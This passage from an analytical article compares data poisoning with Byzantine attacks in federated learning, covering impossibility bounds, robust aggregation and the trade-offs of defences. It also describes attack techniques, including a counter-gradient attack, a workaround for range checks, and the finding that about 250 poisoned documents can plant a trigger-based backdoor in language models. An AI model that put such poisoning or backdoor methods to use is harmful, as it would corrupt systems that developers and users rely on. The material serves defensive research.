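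This does not contradict Theorem 1, which takes the honest datasets as given and lets the attacker choose false data to suit them. Stability compares two different honest datasets while the false data stay the same. A poisoner might match a Byzantine attacker on either honest dataset separately, yet have no single false dataset that does so on both. The difference does not concern how well the model fits the honest training data. Earlier work had found similar guarantees for that under both threats, because in the worst case they distort the direction of each training step equally badly.

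Boudou and colleagues also object that the 2022 proof covers only classic, non-robust training. They are right that the server in that proof adds up all the gradients, and the theorem does not extend to a server that discards some of them, as SMEA does. But the theorem does cover systems made robust by the smoothed penalty, which caps each user's pull. The proof works there because the robustness is built into the loss, so the server still minimizes a convex sum. A rule that selects among gradients, by contrast, can change its selection abruptly from one round to the next.

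## What the result means for data supplied by users

Before 2022, theorists had proved limits on what any server can guarantee when some participants are Byzantine. Farhadkhani and colleagues restated two of these limits for attackers who can only supply data.

### What no algorithm can guarantee

Suppose N users train a shared model and F of them are attackers. Once the honest users have supplied enough data, the system should output a global model close to the average of the honest users' preferred models. The error may be at most C times the spread of those models, which is the largest distance between any two of them. If the honest users all prefer the same model, the spread is zero, and the system must find that model almost exactly, whatever the attackers submit.

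By Corollary 1, no algorithm can do this if F is at least N/2, whatever the value of C. For example, if five of ten users answer according to the model −1 and the other five according to the model 1, either group could be the attackers, so the output would have to be close to both −1 and 1.

Corollary 2 states that C cannot be smaller than F/(N−F). Suppose two of ten users are attackers, and eight users report 0 while two report 1. If the attackers are the two who report 1, the honest users all agree and the right answer is 0. If the attackers are instead two of the eight who report 0, the honest users are six at 0 and two at 1, and the right answer is their average, 0.25. The server receives identical data in both cases, so it must give the same output. That output has to be 0, because the guarantee allows no error when honest users agree. In the second case, this is wrong by 0.25 and the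 spread of honest views is 1, so C must be at least 0.25, or 2/8.

A server could answer 0.125 and halve its worst error, but two attackers could then bias the result even when all the other users agreed. More data from the ten users would not help, because the example already allows each of them to have supplied any amount. The limit on C rises from 0.11 when attackers make up 10% of users to 0.43 at 30% and 0.96 at 49%.

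The median of the honest views is 0 in both cases, but it is not always a better target, because it can also depend on which users are the attackers. With five users at 0 and five at 1, the honest median is 1 if the two attackers are among the zeros and 0 if they are among the ones.

Farhadkhani and colleagues present both corollaries as consequences of the equivalence, but the proofs in their appendix do not use it. The attackers in these proofs answer as honest people with different views would. The argument therefore does not depend on convex losses or gradients, and it applies to any method of turning users' data into a shared model.

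### Outliers and minorities

The obvious defence in the ten-user example is to discard the two users who disagree with everyone else. If those two are sincere, the server excludes a quarter of the honest users and keeps both attackers, whose data look ordinary. Farhadkhani and colleagues call ignoring minorities' views in this way "highly unethical". Earlier work on collaborative learning avoided this problem by assuming that all honest users would answer every query the same way, but that assumption fails for a comment filter.

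Personalized learning partly protects users in the minority, because a dissenter with enough data still gets a local model that fits their views, even if they lose their influence on ρ. Newcomers are less protected because their models stay close to ρ. Attackers can also target local models. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a variant of their counter-gradient attack that targets the average of the other users' local models. On MNIST, the attack made this average model relabel digits as the attacker wanted.

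### What signatures and proofs establish

Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that learning systems should train only on cryptographically signed data, which provably come from a known source. If a platform gives each real person only one signing key, signatures also limit F. Without that limit, one attacker could open enough accounts to outnumber everyone else.

The theorem assumes that users sign their datasets. Its attacker is an authenticated user who signs false data in their own name. Ordinary users may have a motive to do the same, since people often care about what a system recommends to others.

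Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Boudou and colleagues suggest using them to check that each participant's data lie within an appropriate range and that each message is consistent with a dataset the participant committed to before training. They point out that this can prevent Byzantine behaviour but not data poisoning. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, an attacker who must prove correct computation can still approach all the same final models, but has to do so through the choice of data.

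Range checks and committing to a dataset in advance can still make the attack much harder. A range check would reject the single huge data point that is enough to poison linear regression, and in the MNIST experiment the attacker needed far more images once every pixel had to be valid. Committing to a dataset in advance prevents an attacker from reacting during training, as the attackers in the work of Bouaziz and colleagues did.

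A range check on the answers alone achieves less. Suppose no answer in the four-user example may exceed 5. The attacker can no longer answer the query 1 with 34, but can answer the query 0.1 with 3.4, which is consistent with the same false model. Each copy of this data point has a hundredth of the weight in the loss, so the attacker needs a hundred times as many copies.

### Limiting each user's influence

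The unsquared penalty, which caps every user's pull on ρ, defeated the counter-gradient attack in the MNIST test of Farhadkhani and colleagues.

In the four-user example, the honest local models are at 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker wants ρ to be 10. Each user pulls ρ with equal strength. If ρ were above 3, three honest users would pull it down and only the attacker would pull it up. Between 2 and 3, two users pull in each direction, so ρ can settle anywhere in that interval. The attacker can therefore move ρ from 2 to at most 3, however extreme their false model is. Two attackers could not move it past 3 either. With three attackers, the pulls would balance everywhere between 3 and the attackers' false model, so ρ could settle anywhere in that range. This agrees with Corollary 1, which rules out protection once attackers make up half the users.

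In this one-parameter example, the attacker gains nothing by exaggerating, since a sincere user at 10 would have the same effect as a false model at 34. But with several parameters, the geometric median slightly rewards dishonesty. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that designing learning systems in which nobody gains by lying is still mostly an open problem.

A platform can also limit how much data each user supplies. Shejwalkar and colleagues found this limit highly effective against data poisoning, even when the server only averages the users' messages. The poisoners in their study gained influence by accumulating mislabelled examples, which made their updates larger. They used up to a hundred times as many examples as an average user has.

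In a personalized system, such a limit breaks the guarantee of local PAC* learning for honest users and attackers alike. The platform must also restrict the size of each data point, since a single extreme one can be enough for an attack in linear regression.

### Whether Byzantine defences are excessive

Robust aggregation can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 participants whose data differed, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, while the robust rule Krum reached only 46.9%. Other robust rules lost little or no accuracy. MultiKrum reached 86.2%, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each gradient entry before averaging, matched plain averaging.

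Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that large federated systems have little need for sophisticated defences, because attackers control so few participants. They put the practical maximum at 0.1% for data poisoners, which would be a million phones for an app with a billion installations. With plain averaging, that many poisoners lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4% on handwritten characters and from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10. Attackers who falsified their messages did more damage with only 0.01% of participants, lowering accuracy to 73.4% on handwritten characters and 82.9% on CIFAR-10. With robust aggregation rules, even 1% of either kind of attacker usually lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

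These figures assume that the platform keeps out fake accounts. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that a provider facing millions of them should fix its security before it deploys federated learning. That is reasonable advice for a phone keyboard, but social platforms already learn from whatever their accounts do. The study also considers only attacks on overall accuracy. An attacker who wants a comment filter to pass one slur could succeed while barely changing the filter's overall accuracy.

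Another argument against Byzantine defences is based on limits to what each attacker can do. In *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who change the labels of their examples but not the inputs. They measured error by the average squared gradient of the honest participants' loss during training, which would approach zero if training settled at an optimum. If a share δ of participants are attackers, plain averaging leaves an error of order at most δ²A², where A is the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the average honest one. For the trimmed mean, their bound is of order δ²ξ²/(1−2δ)², where ξ is the largest distance between a single honest gradient and the average honest one.

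When honest participants have very different data, A and ξ are of similar size, and averaging has the better bound. Ignoring constant factors, the trimmed mean's bound is about 1.6 times as large as averaging's when 10% of participants are attackers, and 25 times as large when 40% are. Peng and colleagues also proved that, in this case, no algorithm that treats participants alike can achieve an error of lower order than averaging's. An upper bound does not show that the trimmed mean performs this badly in practice, but they also ran experiments with ten participants, one of whom flipped labels. When each participant held the images of a single class, averaging gave the highest accuracy of the five rules tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that every honest participant is then an outlier, so a rule that discards unusual gradients may discard the only information about some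 class. When the researchers instead divided the MNIST images at random, averaging was clearly the worst rule for a linear classifier.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, defend the Byzantine standard. They consider n participants who train one shared model, f of whom can replace their entire datasets. Error here means how far the average honest loss remains above its minimum. They proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm of a broad gradient-based class can guarantee an error below the order of

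(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

Here ζ² is an upper bound on the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the mean honest gradient, so it measures heterogeneity. The constant μ describes how steep the honest loss is away from its minimum. The squared length of the loss's gradient is at least 2μ times the remaining error. Part of the proof resembles the ten-user example, with a small group of participants so far from the rest that the server cannot tell whether they are attackers or an honest minority.

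The same paper proved that combining the trimmed mean with momentum, which smooths each participant's gradients over successive rounds, achieves an error of this order even against Byzantine participants. A server that defends against arbitrary messages therefore already has the best possible guarantee against poisoners, up to constant factors. Boudou and colleagues note that this result assumes honest participants draw fresh data in every round. With fixed datasets, they found the gap described earlier in performance on new data.

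The 2024 paper also compares poisoned data concentrated in a few accounts with poisoned data spread among all of them. If b of every participant's m data points are corrupt, the added error is of order (b/m)(σ²/μ), where σ² measures how much gradients vary within one honest participant's data. If gradients vary more between participants than within each participant's data, the same share of corrupt data does more harm when it fills a few accounts than when it is spread among all of them.

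The results of Peng and colleagues and of Farhadkhani and colleagues are compatible because they assume attackers with different powers. In the 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues, poisoners may submit any data at all, so their gradients can be arbitrarily large and a single poisoner can move a plain average as far as they like. An attacker who can change only the labels does not have this power over a linear classifier. The predicted probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a false label can change the gradient only by an amount proportional to the size of the input, which keeps A finite.

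So which result applies depends on what a platform lets its users supply. If the platform chooses the comments and users only mark them as abusive or acceptable, the situation is close to what Peng and colleagues studied, and averaging may be good enough. If users can also invent comments, or upload arbitrary vectors of numbers, the case for a robust rule is stronger. The share of attackers also matters. At the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, the factor f/n is only 0.001, so the unavoidable error is small unless honest users differ enormously.

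### Recommenders and language models

False data are even harder to dispute in a recommender than in a comment filter, because a like contains no statement that anyone could check. In their 2022 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues say that activists, companies and politicians have strong incentives to fabricate online activity, and warn that health disinformation campaigns could manipulate recommenders to promote uncertified products. But their experiments attacked image classifiers, not a working recommender. The theorem applies to a recommender only if it meets the same conditions, for example by using linear regression on fixed features to predict each user's ratings.

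Language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the open web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this text an attacker must control to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. The required number also stayed nearly constant when they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks.

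The study shows, independently of the equivalence theorem, that false data alone can plant a chosen behaviour in a large neural network. The theorem does not cover such networks, whose losses are not convex and whose parameters are not unique, and the study did not compare poisoned documents with false gradients.

Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data. Corollary 2 and the 2024 lower bound also depend on the share of attackers, but they concern how far attackers can pull a model from what honest users want overall. A backdoor only needs to change the model's behaviour on inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is rare enough, no honest document contradicts the poisoned ones, however large the training set is.

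Souly and colleagues conclude that backdoors may be easier to plant in large models than researchers had believed, because the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same as the training set grows. If a developer limits each website to a fixed percentage of the training data, the number of documents the website may contribute grows with the training set. A limit would therefore have to be a fixed number of documents per source, and it would work only if the developer could tell which sources belong to the same person.
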